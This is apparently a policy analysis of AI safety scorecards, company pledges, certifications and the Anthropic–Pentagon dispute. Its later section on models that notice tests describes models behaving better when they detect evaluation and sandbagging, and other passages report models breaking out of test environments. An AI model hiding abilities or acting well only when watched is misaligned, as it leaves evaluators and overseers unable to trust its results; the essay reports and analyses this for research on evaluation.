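The three top scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, sell mainly to other businesses. A business that builds a product on someone else's model takes on some of the model's risks, so it has a reason to ask how the model was made, which consumers rarely do. Demand from business customers may therefore explain the high scores better than the index does. However, one company refused to take part, saying that this kind of transparency was not appropriate for developers that serve businesses.

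The index may have had a small effect on what companies publish about protecting their model weights, an issue that matters more for safety. The study of the White House pledges found that, by the end of 2024, 11 of 16 companies had published nothing about how they protected their weights. In the 2025 transparency index, eight of 13 companies described their precautions, and Wan and colleagues say that some did so because of the index. The two studies covered different companies, so the figures do not measure how much disclosure improved. They also do not show whether the weights are any safer.

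### Grades on the AI Safety Index

The first AI Safety Index, in 2024, covered six companies and used a longer and less focused survey than later editions did. The next three are easier to compare, although the Future of Life Institute adjusted the indicators and the panel each time. The table shows each company's score out of 4.3 and whether it answered the survey.

| Company | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
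|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64, no | 2.67, yes | 2.66, yes |
| OpenAI | 2.10, yes | 2.31, yes | 2.28, yes |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76, no | 2.08, yes | 2.01, yes |
| Meta | 1.06, no | 1.10, no | 1.32, yes |
| xAI | 1.23, yes | 1.17, yes | 0.65, no |
| Z.ai | 0.62, yes | 1.12, yes | 0.88, yes |
| DeepSeek | 0.37, no | 1.02, no | 0.47, no |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not rated | 0.98, no | 0.87, no |
| Mistral | Not rated | Not rated | 0.33, no |

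The average score of the seven companies in all three editions rose from 1.40 to 1.64 in late 2025, then fell to 1.47 by the following summer, losing most of that gain. Between the last two editions, Meta's letter grade rose, while those of OpenAI, Z.ai, xAI and DeepSeek fell. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Alibaba kept the same grades. OpenAI's grade fell from C+ to C, although its score dropped by only 0.03 points.

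In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute advised Meta to complete its survey. Meta did so for the next edition of the index and rose from sixth place to fourth. Some of that rise may come from answering the survey rather than from safer practices. Answering earns credit for information sharing, the domain in which Meta improved most, from D- to D+. The answers also gave reviewers evidence for other domains. Sixteen of the 35 questions are about whistleblowing, for example, and Meta's governance grade rose from D to D+.

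Meta could therefore have earned part of its higher grade without changing anything inside the company. But some of its progress seems real, because the reviewers found that it had tested its models more, described possible disasters in more detail and offered rewards to outsiders who find catastrophic flaws.

The same problem makes xAI's fall hard to interpret. The company answered both surveys in 2025 but not the one in 2026, and its grade fell from D to F. About three-quarters of the fall came from information sharing, where it went from C to D, and governance, where it went from D to F. xAI may have become more secretive without becoming less careful, or it may have stopped answering because its answers would have been worse. The reviewers also criticized xAI over reports that its chatbot had produced sexual images of minors on a large scale, but it already had an F for current harms,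 so this could not lower its grade.

Answering the survey does not guarantee a better grade. Google DeepMind answered for the first time in autumn 2025, and its governance grade rose from D to C-, but its information sharing grade fell from B to C. The institute added three indicators to the information sharing domain in the same edition.

DeepSeek has never answered the survey, yet its score went from 0.37 to 1.02 and back to 0.47. Its safety work is unlikely to have nearly tripled in quality in five months and then fallen by more than half. In December 2025 the institute gave reviewers a summary of Chinese regulation for the first time, and two new reviewers joined the panel. Before the next edition, two reviewers left and one joined. These changes may have moved DeepSeek's score more than its conduct did, and they could easily have produced a rise as large as Meta's 0.22.

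Participation in the survey has grown, but less than the institute's statements suggest. The institute's press release *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) announced that five leading companies had taken part "for the first time". OpenAI, xAI and Z.ai had already answered in July 2025, so only Anthropic and Google DeepMind were new. In July 2026 Meta joined and xAI left, so the total was still five, out of nine companies instead of eight.

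### Did companies take the advice?

The institute gives each company recommendations, so readers can check whether the company followed them. In July 2025 it urged Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI to publish their full whistleblowing policies, as OpenAI had done. A good policy sets out how staff can report a danger without being punished.

That December the institute's Max Tegmark cited Google's openness about its policy as an example of progress, according to Kulp (2025), in *It's 'kind of jarring'*. The timing fits his claim, since Google DeepMind had shared details of the policy with the institute in the survey that October. But Google DeepMind did not publish the policy, and in July 2026 the Future of Life Institute still counted only Anthropic and OpenAI as having published one. Google's openness is a small success for the index, but there is no evidence that the policy itself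 improved.

Anthropic is a better example because, within a year, it did exactly what the Future of Life Institute had recommended. The institute reported in December 2025 that Anthropic had shared more details of its whistleblowing policy and promised to release a public version soon, and by July 2026 it had done so. Anthropic may have been preparing a policy anyway, because California had passed SB 53 in the meantime, which protects AI company staff who report serious dangers.

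OpenAI published its whistleblowing policy in response to press coverage, not a grade. According to the Future of Life Institute, it did so only after journalists revealed that the policy contained highly restrictive clauses against criticising the company. A scandal about a specific document was harder to ignore than a general report card, and it was clear what OpenAI had to fix.

Meta shared some details of its policy but did not publish it, and xAI did not publish one either. Only one of the four companies had therefore followed this advice after a year, although it costs little. More ambitious advice has fared worse:

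- The institute asked Z.ai and DeepSeek to publish safety frameworks in July 2025. Neither had done so a year later, though Z.ai had promised one at an international summit in Seoul in 2024.
- It asked every company for a first plan, however imperfect, for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. In 2026 the reviewers found no explicit strategy even at the three leading companies.
- It asked OpenAI and Google DeepMind in December 2025 to lobby less against state safety laws. The reviewers were still complaining about both companies' political conduct in July 2026.

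Praise did not keep good practices going either. In July 2025 the institute praised Anthropic for not training on users' data and for being the only company to run a trial with human participants on whether its model increased the risk of bioterrorism. By December, Anthropic's latest risk assessment included no such trial, and the company had moved towards training on users' conversations by default. In the 2026 edition, no company had run a human trial on the model the reviewers assessed. Anthropic's overall score hardly changed throughout, and it still ranked first after dropping two practices that had set it apart.

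### Weaker promises to pause

The most important change between the editions was that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta weakened or dropped their promises to pause. Anthropic replaced a commitment to pause on its own with one to consider pausing, depending on what its competitors do. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets it adjust its safety requirements if a rival behaves less carefully. The reviewers judged that Google DeepMind had in effect cancelled the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework, and that Meta had also backslid.

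Some of the companies gave competition as the reason. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each said they supported having the option to slow or pause development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. No company offered to go first, and according to the institute, all of these statements depended on several well-funded companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopping at the same time on terms each could verify.

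The argument for these conditions is that pausing alone is costly for a company and may not make anyone safer, since a less careful rival could release a dangerous model anyway. The reviewers reply that if every company waits for the others, none will stop, so they want the promise to pause to hold whatever competitors do.

The disagreement is partly about how rivals would respond. A pause by the leading company might shame others into pausing or prompt governments to act, but it might also just change who leads. No AI company has paused for long enough to find out. The companies also haven't said what would trigger a joint pause, what would end it or who would decide, so any of them can always say that the conditions of its promise to pause have not been met.

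Stuart Russell, a computer scientist on the panel, goes further. The Future of Life Institute quotes him as saying that companies now plan to release systems even when doing so is demonstrably unsafe. The new wording permits such releases, but that doesn't prove companies plan them. Axios also points out that several reviewers are prominent advocates with strong concerns about advanced AI, so they may judge such changes harshly. However, the frameworks are public, so anyone can compare the old promises with the new ones.

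The index's reviewers barely penalized the retreat. Between December 2025 and July 2026, the grade for safety frameworks rose from C+ to B- at Anthropic and from D+ to C- at Meta. OpenAI kept its C+, and only Google DeepMind's grade fell, from C+ to C. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", in the same edition in which Anthropic's grade rose. The reviewers seem to have given more credit for longer and more detailed frameworks than they took away for the weaker promise.

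A manager who cared only about the grade would learn that adding detail raises it and that dropping an expensive promise lowers it only a little. The retreat did attract bad publicity, and Axios made it the headline of its article on the index. Any damage to reputation probably came from coverage like this, not from the grades.

### Other explanations

Many of the changes the index recorded have causes independent of it. The most obvious is California's SB 53, a law on safety frameworks that passed between the index's second and third editions.

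The five companies with published frameworks are all American-owned, while the four without one are Chinese or French. The institute had been urging Z.ai and DeepSeek to publish one for a year, and Alibaba for about seven months. If reputational pressure were enough, at least one of them might have responded. This comparison is rough, because Chinese companies answer to a different regulatory system and may care less about an American scorecard. SB 53 cannot explain the first frameworks, which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had before it passed, but it better explains why companies have updated and expanded them. For example, xAI had only a draft in July 2025 and a formal framework by December.

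SB 53 may also have encouraged weaker promises. Breaking a voluntary pledge risks bad publicity, but breaking a published framework covered by SB 53 is illegal, so a company's lawyers would prefer that it promise to "consider" a pause rather than commit to one. Competition would push companies in the same direction, so the law's effect is uncertain.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI explains some changes better than either index does. It gives companies one way to comply with the EU's AI Act and lists harmful manipulation by AI among the serious risks they should assess. Google then added manipulation to its safety framework. Wan and colleagues treat this as a sign of the code's influence, while the institute lists it among Google DeepMind's achievements. Companies that signed the code averaged about 11 points more on the transparency index than those that didn't,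 but probably because more transparent companies were more likely to sign. The code appeared midway through the 2025 edition, and Wan and colleagues think it had not yet affected the scores.

Lawsuits can push companies to improve safety or to disclose less. Families have sued OpenAI and Google over deaths that they blame on chatbots, which gives both companies a reason to improve their safeguards regardless of their grades. Copyright cases, one of which Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, give companies a reason to say less about their training data. Wan and colleagues note that publishing evidence of a model's risks could also expose a company to legal claims. The decline in transparency may be partly due to legal advice.

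The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face came too late to affect any of the grades, but it makes later changes in company behavior harder to attribute to them. If OpenAI gets a better grade for testing or internal controls in the next edition, the attack will be a more likely cause than the C it received that summer. Penalties under the EU's AI Act also became available on 2 August, so improvements in the next edition could have at least two major causes other than the grades.

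We can sort the main changes by the four levels of response and give the most likely cause of each. The ratings are a leading explanation only for disclosures.

| Level | What changed | Likeliest cause |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Companies published new facts on 16.6 indicators on average in 2024 | The transparency index |
| Disclosure | Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta began answering the survey | The AI Safety Index |
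| Disclosure | Anthropic published its whistleblowing policy | The AI Safety Index, perhaps with SB 53 |
| Disclosure | Meta, OpenAI and AI21 Labs withheld facts they used to publish | Competition and lawsuits |
| Disclosure | xAI stopped answering the survey | Unknown |
| Written policy | Five companies published or updated fuller safety frameworks | SB 53 and the EU's rules |
| Written policy | Google added manipulation to its framework | The EU code |
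| Written policy | Four companies weakened their promises to pause | Competition |
| Practice | Meta tested its models more | Unclear |
| Practice | Anthropic left out the human trial and moved towards training on users' conversations | Unclear |
| Costly decision | Anthropic gave up a Pentagon contract over limits on its model's use | Its own red lines on surveillance and autonomous weapons |
| Costly decision | OpenAI paused some training for two weeks | The Hugging Face attack and a test result |

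OpenAI paused right after a serious accident, even though it had already loosened its written commitments. Such commitments matter more when nothing has gone wrong yet and a company has only a worrying test result, with a rival about to release a similar model.

### What a fair comparison would need

To measure the effect of a grade, we would need to compare graded companies with ungraded ones that face the same laws, lawsuits and competitors. For the AI Safety Index, the closest matches are Amazon and Microsoft, which publish safety frameworks but are not graded. A researcher could score the safety work of all the large American developers for each year since 2023 and see whether Google and Meta improved more than Amazon and Microsoft after the index was first published.

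This would still be a weak test. Two ungraded companies are too few to average out their peculiarities, and other scorecards rate both of them. They can also act on the advice that the institute gives their rivals, which would hide part of the index's effect.

The scores would also need to be comparable. One panel could regrade the evidence from every edition in a single sitting, using the same indicators and leaving out the survey answers. This would remove the effect of new reviewers and of companies joining or leaving the survey. It would also miss real improvements that a company disclosed only in the survey, so the researcher should report the grades both with and without the answers.

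The institute could run a better test by comparing recommendations instead of companies. Its July 2026 edition made 30 key recommendations to nine companies. It could publish a random half of the next set and send the rest to the companies privately, then check six months later which ones they had followed. A new law or a scandal at one company would affect both kinds of recommendation, so it would not bias the result. This resembles the Wisconsin hospital study, in which some hospitals got a public report and others a private one.

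The difference between the two halves would measure what publicity adds to private advice, which is most of what a scorecard is meant to offer. The test would take several editions, because with 15 recommendations in each half, companies could easily follow eight in one and four in the other by chance. The institute would also have to keep some criticisms private for six months, and it might reasonably refuse to do that with the most urgent ones.

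## Prizes, certificates and pledges for AI companies, and who responds to them

Companies have little control over their scorecard grades, but they choose which certificates to apply for, which industry bodies to join and which agreements to sign. They earn most of this recognition by having procedures or making promises. The most prestigious honours in AI go to individuals, usually for work that has little to do with safety.

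### What a company can earn, and how it could lose it

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is the international standard for managing AI. To earn a certificate, a company must assess the risks and effects of its AI systems, name the people responsible for them, audit itself and fix the problems it finds. A certification firm hired by the company, not ISO, issues the certificate. The firm normally returns every year, reassesses everything after three years, and can withdraw the certificate. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had earned one.

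The yearly visits make this certificate harder to keep than most honours. But like the older quality management standard, it covers how a company runs its work, and a well-run company could still release a dangerous model. Another weakness, shared with credit ratings, is that the company pays the firm that judges it.

A newer certificate, AIUC-1, examines products more directly. It involves technical tests of AI agents, repeated every quarter (Desai, 2026, *Schellman CEO*). A professional body for accountants now offers it together with a conventional audit of a company's controls. Frequent retesting makes sense when companies replace their models every few months.

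Membership in the Frontier Model Forum is a looser kind of recognition. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the forum in July 2023 to cooperate on safety, and Amazon and Meta joined later. A new member must build frontier models, show a strong commitment to safety and contribute to joint projects. The forum decides who qualifies, so its members judge their own competitors. They also have a reason not to expel a member, because doing so would embarrass them all.

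On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that each company promised to monitor its models' abilities and behaviour, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent auditor and put an independent board committee in charge of oversight. The companies also promised to keep their models from hacking into other systems, after Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had disclosed cases of models reaching beyond their tests. No law enforces the accord. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI firms should police themselves.

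The promises had no dates until 3 December, when the companies agreed on a timetable with the government's AI task force, as described in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a timeline for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to have the board committee meet. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, and they report to the company's own board.

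The companies will therefore hire auditors a month before the standards are due. The standards are also internal, so a company could set easy ones and pay an auditor to confirm that it had met them. The signatories have agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards, which may make this harder.

Desai, whose firm sells AI audits, points out that the accord does not define who may be an auditor or what makes one independent. Two developers could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality, and an auditor might judge controls it had helped design. Desai proposes minimum qualifications, disclosure of business ties, outside review of auditors' work and reports that make clear what the audit did not cover. The firm would gain from such rules, and Desai accepts that expensive audits could shut out smaller developers. The proposals are still sensible, but none of them changes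 who pays the auditor.

Five of the nine companies in the AI Safety Index signed the accord, if we count SpaceX as signing for its subsidiary xAI. The same five had already published safety frameworks. A customer therefore can't use a signature to distinguish Anthropic, which the index graded C+, from xAI, which got an F. The White House (2023) announced the last such pledge, a set of voluntary commitments from seven companies that July and eight more in September. By the end of 2024, the companies' own publications showed that they had kept only about half of those commitments on average.

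Personal honours reach the people who make a company's most expensive decisions, but they reward things other than safety. TIME magazine's list of the 100 most influential people in AI rewards influence, so the head of a company graded F for safety could appear on it. According to the Future of Life Institute, two of the seven reviewers who gave those grades have been on the list.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with his colleague John Jumper and the biochemist David Baker. Hassabis and Jumper won for an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. The Nobel Foundation does not take prizes back, so Hassabis will keep his whatever Google DeepMind does about safety. The prize might still help indirectly, since people may listen more closely to a Nobel laureate who supports a pause in AI development.

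| Recognition | What it takes | Who checks | How a holder could lose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | Procedures for managing AI risks | A certification firm that the company pays | The firm withdraws it |
| AIUC-1 certificate | Passing technical tests of an AI agent | Outside assessors | Failing a quarterly retest |
| Frontier Model Forum membership | Building frontier models, commitment to safety, joint projects | The forum | Other members would have to act |
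| White House Accord | A signature, then internal controls and an audit | An auditor that the company chooses, and its own board | No formal penalty |
| TIME's AI list | Influence | The magazine's editors | Editors choose again each year |
| Nobel Prize in Chemistry | A major discovery | The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences | It cannot |

### Four prizes tried on the 2026 grades

Suppose a foundation wanted to add a prize to the AI Safety Index. The Summer 2026 scores show who would have won under four different rules. On the institute's scale, a C is 2.0 and a B is 3.0. The improvement award goes to the company whose score has risen most since December 2025.

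| Prize | Winners on the July 2026 scores | Who would have a reason to do more |
|---|---|---|
| First place | Anthropic (2.66) | Hardly anyone, since OpenAI is 0.38 behind |
| Pass mark at C | Anthropic, OpenAI (2.28) and Google DeepMind (2.01) | Google DeepMind, to stay above the line |
| Pass mark at B | Nobody | Anthropic, which is 0.34 short |
| Most improved | Meta (up 0.22) | Companies with low scores |

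Anthropic would win first prize without changing its behavior. It has ranked first in all three comparable editions, and OpenAI's largest gain between consecutive editions was 0.21, little more than half of what it would need to catch up.

A pass mark at C would give three companies a prize without requiring them to improve. Google DeepMind would pass by 0.01, a margin too small to be meaningful. If four reviewers graded one domain and one of them lowered the company's grade from a C to a C-, its overall score would fall by about 0.0125 and it would fail. Meta would have a reason to improve, but three more gains as large as its last one would take it only to 1.98, still short of a C.

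A pass mark at B is the only one of these rules that gives the leading company something to work for. Anthropic would score about 3.01 if the panel raised all six of its domain grades by one step, such as from B- to B. Publishing more would not be enough, because even an A+ for information sharing would close only about half the gap. Anthropic would probably have to act on some of the institute's harder recommendations, such as setting numerical danger thresholds, strengthening its safeguards on military use and restoring its promise to pause. The drawback is that the foundation might give no prize for years and have to put up with the awkward publicity, because the other companies are far behind. OpenAI is 0.72 short and has gained only 0.18 since July 2025.

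The improvement award would go to Meta, the only company whose score rose, though part of its gain may come from answering the survey. In December 2025 the award would have gone to DeepSeek, whose score had risen by 0.65, but it had lost most of that gain by July. The next winner could be xAI, which might regain much of its lost score by answering the survey again, so a company could win a prize for resuming something it had stopped.

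Comparing each company with its own best earlier score would solve most of this. Meta would still have won in July 2026. To win the next award, xAI would have to beat its earlier best of 1.23 and DeepSeek its earlier best of 1.02, so neither could win just by regaining points it had lost. A foundation could sensibly offer both this award and a pass mark at B, because the award motivates weak companies and the pass mark motivates the strongest.

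### What Anthropic lost by refusing the Pentagon

These prizes would matter only if someone cared who won. The closest thing to a test came in early 2026, when Anthropic publicly rejected the Pentagon's terms and a rival replaced it within days.

That January Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. Anthropic's terms prohibited using its model, Claude, for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and gave the company until 27 February to accept the language. Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth formally found that Claude was a supply chain risk, and three days later the department ordered its removal within 180 days. These dates come from Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026),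 which draws on a later court opinion.

OpenAI replaced Anthropic on a deal worth up to $200 million, according to *Anthropic's Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Particle News, a news aggregator, puts Anthropic's annualised revenue that February at roughly $14 billion. Even if the contract had paid out in full in one year, it would have been worth about 1.4% of that revenue.

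The label was a much greater threat to Anthropic than the lost contract. Hegseth at first interpreted it so broadly that Fortune (2026) thought Amazon, Google and Nvidia might have to sell their stakes in the company. Amodei replied that the label applied only when customers used Claude as a direct part of military contracts, and so did not affect the vast majority of customers. Fortune (2026) reported that Microsoft's lawyers also thought it could keep working with Anthropic outside defence, and that Lockheed Martin, an arms manufacturer, expected little disruption because it did not depend on any one AI supplier.

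Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and by June the department said it had already moved at least two-thirds of its AI work to other suppliers, according to Fortune (2026).

Anthropic sued, and in August a federal court in California largely sided with the company, finding that the government had retaliated against it and violated its right to free speech. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation by two votes to one. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case.

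### How customers reacted

Consumers responded at once, according to data from the app-tracking firm Sensor Tower in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026). On Saturday 28 February, the day OpenAI announced its deal, about four times as many Americans uninstalled ChatGPT as on the day before. Claude's American downloads rose by 37% on the Friday and by another 51% on the Saturday. On 2 March Claude had more American downloads than ChatGPT for the first time.

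The effect on OpenAI was much smaller than these figures suggest. ChatGPT's daily users in America fell only 2% from the previous week. Its mobile audience was about 60 times as large as Claude's, so Claude's audience would have more than doubled even if only 2% of ChatGPT's users had switched to it.

The backlash against ChatGPT was also short-lived, according to 9to5Mac, which reported that the app had returned to the top of the App Store. Claude had been climbing before the dispute began. EMARKETER's *Claude surges past ChatGPT on iOS* quotes an Anthropic spokesperson as saying that the app was 42nd on 8 February and in the top ten nearly every day after that. ChatGPT's share of daily American users of AI apps had been falling for longer, from 69% in January 2025 to 45% a year later, and much of the lost share went to Google's Gemini.

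Google had no part in the dispute, so Gemini can serve as a comparison. Its American downloads rose by 9% while Claude's were surging, compared with a usual daily rise of 2%. A general rise in interest may therefore explain some of Claude's gain, but not most of it. The comparison is rough, because some people who left ChatGPT in protest may have gone to Gemini.

Business customers are worth more to Anthropic than people who download an app out of anger, and they are slower to switch suppliers. Ramp, which provides corporate cards and expense software, counts how many of its American business customers pay each AI company.

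| Month | Businesses paying Anthropic | Businesses paying OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 16.7% | 36.8% |
| January 2026 | 19.5% | 35.9% |
| April 2026 | 34.4% | 32.3% |

The first two rows come from Ramp's *Anthropic's breakout month* (2026) and the last from Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption*. Anthropic's 2.8-point gain in January, before the dispute, was already one of its largest. Three more months at that rate would have taken it to 27.9%, 6.5 points below the level it reached. But its growth had been speeding up for a year, and a better product would produce the same pattern. By August, Kitson's *OpenAI regains ground in the corporate AI market* (2026) was describing a shift back towards OpenAI in Ramp's data. The data cover only Ramp's customers, which may not be typical firms.

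A company that refuses a powerful customer on principle might fear that other businesses will see it as unreliable and leave. These figures show that any such losses were too small to stop Anthropic's growth.

### Investors, staff and judges

Investors did not abandon the company either. Anthropic's valuation rose from $380 billion in February, just before the dispute, to about $965 billion a few months later. Its annualised revenue grew from roughly $14 billion to $47 billion over about the same period, according to Particle News. That growth is enough to explain investors' enthusiasm, whether or not they admired the company's principles. PBS News' *Anthropic files for potentially the biggest IPO ever* (2026) reports that Anthropic filed in October for what may be the largest stock market launch ever, only weeks after Amodei published an essay in favour of slowing the most advanced AI.

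But Anthropic warned in its prospectus, Nolan reports, that the dispute could do it "significant reputational harm" regardless of how the court cases end, and that customers might delay or cancel purchases. Companies tend to list every risk they can think of in such documents, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning is not evidence that customers were leaving. It does show that the company's lawyers thought a stand on safety could damage its reputation as well as improve it.

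Judges took that harsher view of the refusal. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas as saying that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to block military uses that the department considered legitimate. People who downloaded Claude that weekend believed Anthropic would stand by its limits, while the department worried that it might impose them without asking. A safety award has the same problem, because it may lead some audiences to trust a company and others to avoid it.

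Staff responses are harder to observe than customer responses. App downloads change within a day, while a researcher may take months to change jobs and may move for the salary, the computing power or the colleagues. If applications to Anthropic had surged in March, its rising value would have been hard to rule out as a cause, because it made the company's shares more attractive. The best evidence would come from asking researchers with offers from several companies why they chose one, preferably before they had a reason to defend the choice.

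### Why one case proves little

*Pathways to AGI* (2026) is more optimistic, taking Claude's rise in the App Store as a sign that Anthropic's mission and commercial interests may fit together better than its critics assumed. The dispute is a rare example of a company making a costly safety decision and prospering afterwards. But many other things were happening at the time, and we can't know how Anthropic would have done if it had accepted the terms.

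OpenAI's deal also came at almost the same time as Anthropic's refusal. Some people may have downloaded Claude to reward Anthropic, and others to punish OpenAI. If most were punishing OpenAI, a company that refused a contract when no rival was ready to take it would attract far fewer customers. Users left OpenAI even though it claimed to have won the safeguards Anthropic had wanted, so they may have been reacting to any military deal, whatever its terms.

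The issue was unusually easy to understand. Anyone can picture being watched by a government or attacked by a drone, but few people would notice if a company spent two extra months testing whether its model could help someone make a virus. A cabinet minister also gave a famous company a public deadline, and the press covered it constantly. No rating or prize was involved, and an award ceremony is unlikely to attract that much attention.

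Anthropic's score on the AI Safety Index barely changed after the dispute. The reviewers criticized its other military work, including a reported link to a strike on a school in Minab that killed many civilians.

### A prize for a costly decision

A jury could fill the gap left by existing ratings by honouring a single decision instead of a year's record. The Future of Life Institute has already done this for individuals. In 2017 it gave its first Future of Life Award to the family of Vasili Arkhipov, a Soviet naval officer who refused to approve the launch of a nuclear torpedo during the Cuban Missile Crisis. The prize could not have influenced his refusal, because it came 55 years later, after his death.

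The award could influence companies only if it were given regularly and managers knew about it before they made their decisions. Even then, like a good grade, it could probably change only a decision that was already close.

The jury would also have to decide which refusals deserved a prize. If it had honoured Anthropic in March, it would have taken sides in a political fight that was still in the courts, and by July the criticism over Minab would have embarrassed the jury. Waiting until the facts were clear would avoid this, but by then the people who decided to refuse might have left, and rivals would have less reason to copy the refusal.

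Such a prize would also favour companies that respond dramatically to a failure over those that prevent one. OpenAI's two-week pause in some of its training could make a strong entry, but the company paused only after its models had broken out of a test environment. A company whose test environment had held would have had no reason to pause and therefore nothing to enter.

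## Gaming and capture risks in AI safety ratings

The known gaming of AI safety ratings is milder than that of some other rankings. Companies mostly earn credit for what they say, which breaks no rules. Nobody has shown that an AI safety rater changed a score under pressure, as World Bank staff did, or that an AI company sent a rater false figures, as some universities did.

### Credit for documents

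According to the Future of Life Institute, its AI Safety Index gave the four companies without a published safety framework a little credit for signing safety pledges, though one reviewer dismissed the pledges as "generic". Two of the four, Mistral and Z.ai, had signed the 2024 Seoul commitments, which included a promise to publish a safety framework. Mistral still got an F for safety frameworks, and Z.ai got a D-.

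Ratings can also rely on companies' descriptions of their own practice. The institute gave its reviewers evidence that described Anthropic's framework as "substantially implemented", based on Anthropic's answer to the survey. Nothing suggests that the answer was false, but the institute had no way to check it.

Companies can also benefit from disclosing nothing. OpenAI was the only company to disclose how its outside safety tests relate to its staff's use of a new model, and it admitted that the tests had finished only after broad internal use had begun. The institute then urged only OpenAI to assess the risks of internal use earlier. Other companies may have done the same or worse without disclosing it.

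Public documents can be more confident than the private ones behind them. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of a risk report that Anthropic wrote in August 2026. In the public version, the company wrote that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was a factor of just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that a factor above two was plausible.

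METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, read the private version and calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's own indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had crossed the company's early warning threshold. A rater with only the public version would have seen a clear answer and not known that Anthropic had doubts about it.

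A company can also get credit for a promise and rewrite it later. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all weakened their promises to pause. xAI's draft framework contained specific danger thresholds, but the final version of August 2025 did not. Stelling and colleagues note that Grok 4, which xAI had released in July, exceeded the draft's thresholds in tests of hacking ability. The timing looks bad, but companies circulate drafts to revise them, and xAI may have had another reason for removing the thresholds.

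Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that ratings like theirs could encourage companies to make strong promises mainly for their reputation. They add that without a log of changes and the reasons for them, outsiders cannot easily tell a sensible update from a retreat. California's SB 53 now allows fines of up to $1 million each time a company violates its own framework. That is at most 0.2% of yearly revenue for any company classed as large under the law, so one fine would rarely outweigh the profit from releasing a model on time.

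### Models that notice the test

Raters can avoid relying on a company's flattering documents by testing its model directly, but this works only if the model behaves in the test as it would elsewhere. Volkswagen's diesel cars had software that cleaned up the exhaust only when it detected an emissions test. An AI model can do something similar without anyone intending it, because it can learn during training to recognize tests.

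The International AI Safety Report, a review by more than a hundred experts, concluded in February 2026 that models were telling tests from real use more often. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a document published that month describing the model's tests, contains an example. Apollo Research, an outside tester, found no serious misbehaviour in its early checks. But the model's outputs mentioned the possibility of being in a test so often that Apollo did not expect to learn much about its real behaviour without many more experiments.

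Recognising a test matters only if it changes how a model behaves. In 2025 Anthropic's researchers took an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and suppressed internal activity that seemed to represent the idea of being in a test. The model then misbehaved somewhat more often. This is only moderate evidence that some of its good conduct depended on suspecting a test, because suppressing internal activity can also disrupt a model in other ways.

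A rating could then put companies in the wrong order. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one model misbehaves in 10% of risky situations but recognises 80% of tests and behaves perfectly in those. A tester would see it misbehave in 2% of tests. A second model misbehaves in 5% of risky situations and never recognises a test, so the tester would see 5%. The first model would get the better rating despite misbehaving twice as often outside tests. If its next version misbehaved in 1% of tests, the tester could not tell whether it had become safer or better at spotting tests.

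Some tests are more exposed to this than others. FAR.AI's leaderboard should be fairly resistant, because a real attacker's request looks much like a tester's, so a model that refuses anything resembling a test will probably refuse the attacker too. The problem is worse for tests of what a model does on its own initiative when it has access to files, email or other software, because real work may look nothing like the test. Tests for dangerous abilities have a different weakness. Stelling and colleagues warn of sandbagging, in which a model hides what it can do. Such a model would seem to need fewer safeguards.

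It is unknown whether any model has earned a good public rating by recognizing tests and behaving better during them, and good test results cannot settle this. Testers can make their scenarios more realistic, compare the results with records of real use, or look in the model's internal activity for signs that it recognizes tests. They usually need the company's help for the last two.

### What the raters have at stake

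The institute that publishes the AI Safety Index has an interest in two of its indicators, which record whether a company answered the institute's survey and whether it endorsed the October 2025 Superintelligence Statement, which the institute organised. The statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it will be safe and controllable.

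These are two of the ten indicators for information sharing, one of six equally weighted domains. Reviewers choose how much each indicator counts, so nobody outside the panel can calculate the exact effect, but the maximum effect is easy to calculate for any given weight.

| Weight within the information sharing grade | Most that the indicators could add to an overall score out of 4.3 |
|---|---|
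| One indicator, counting for a tenth | 0.07 |
| Both, counting for a fifth | 0.14 |
| Both, counting for half | 0.36 |

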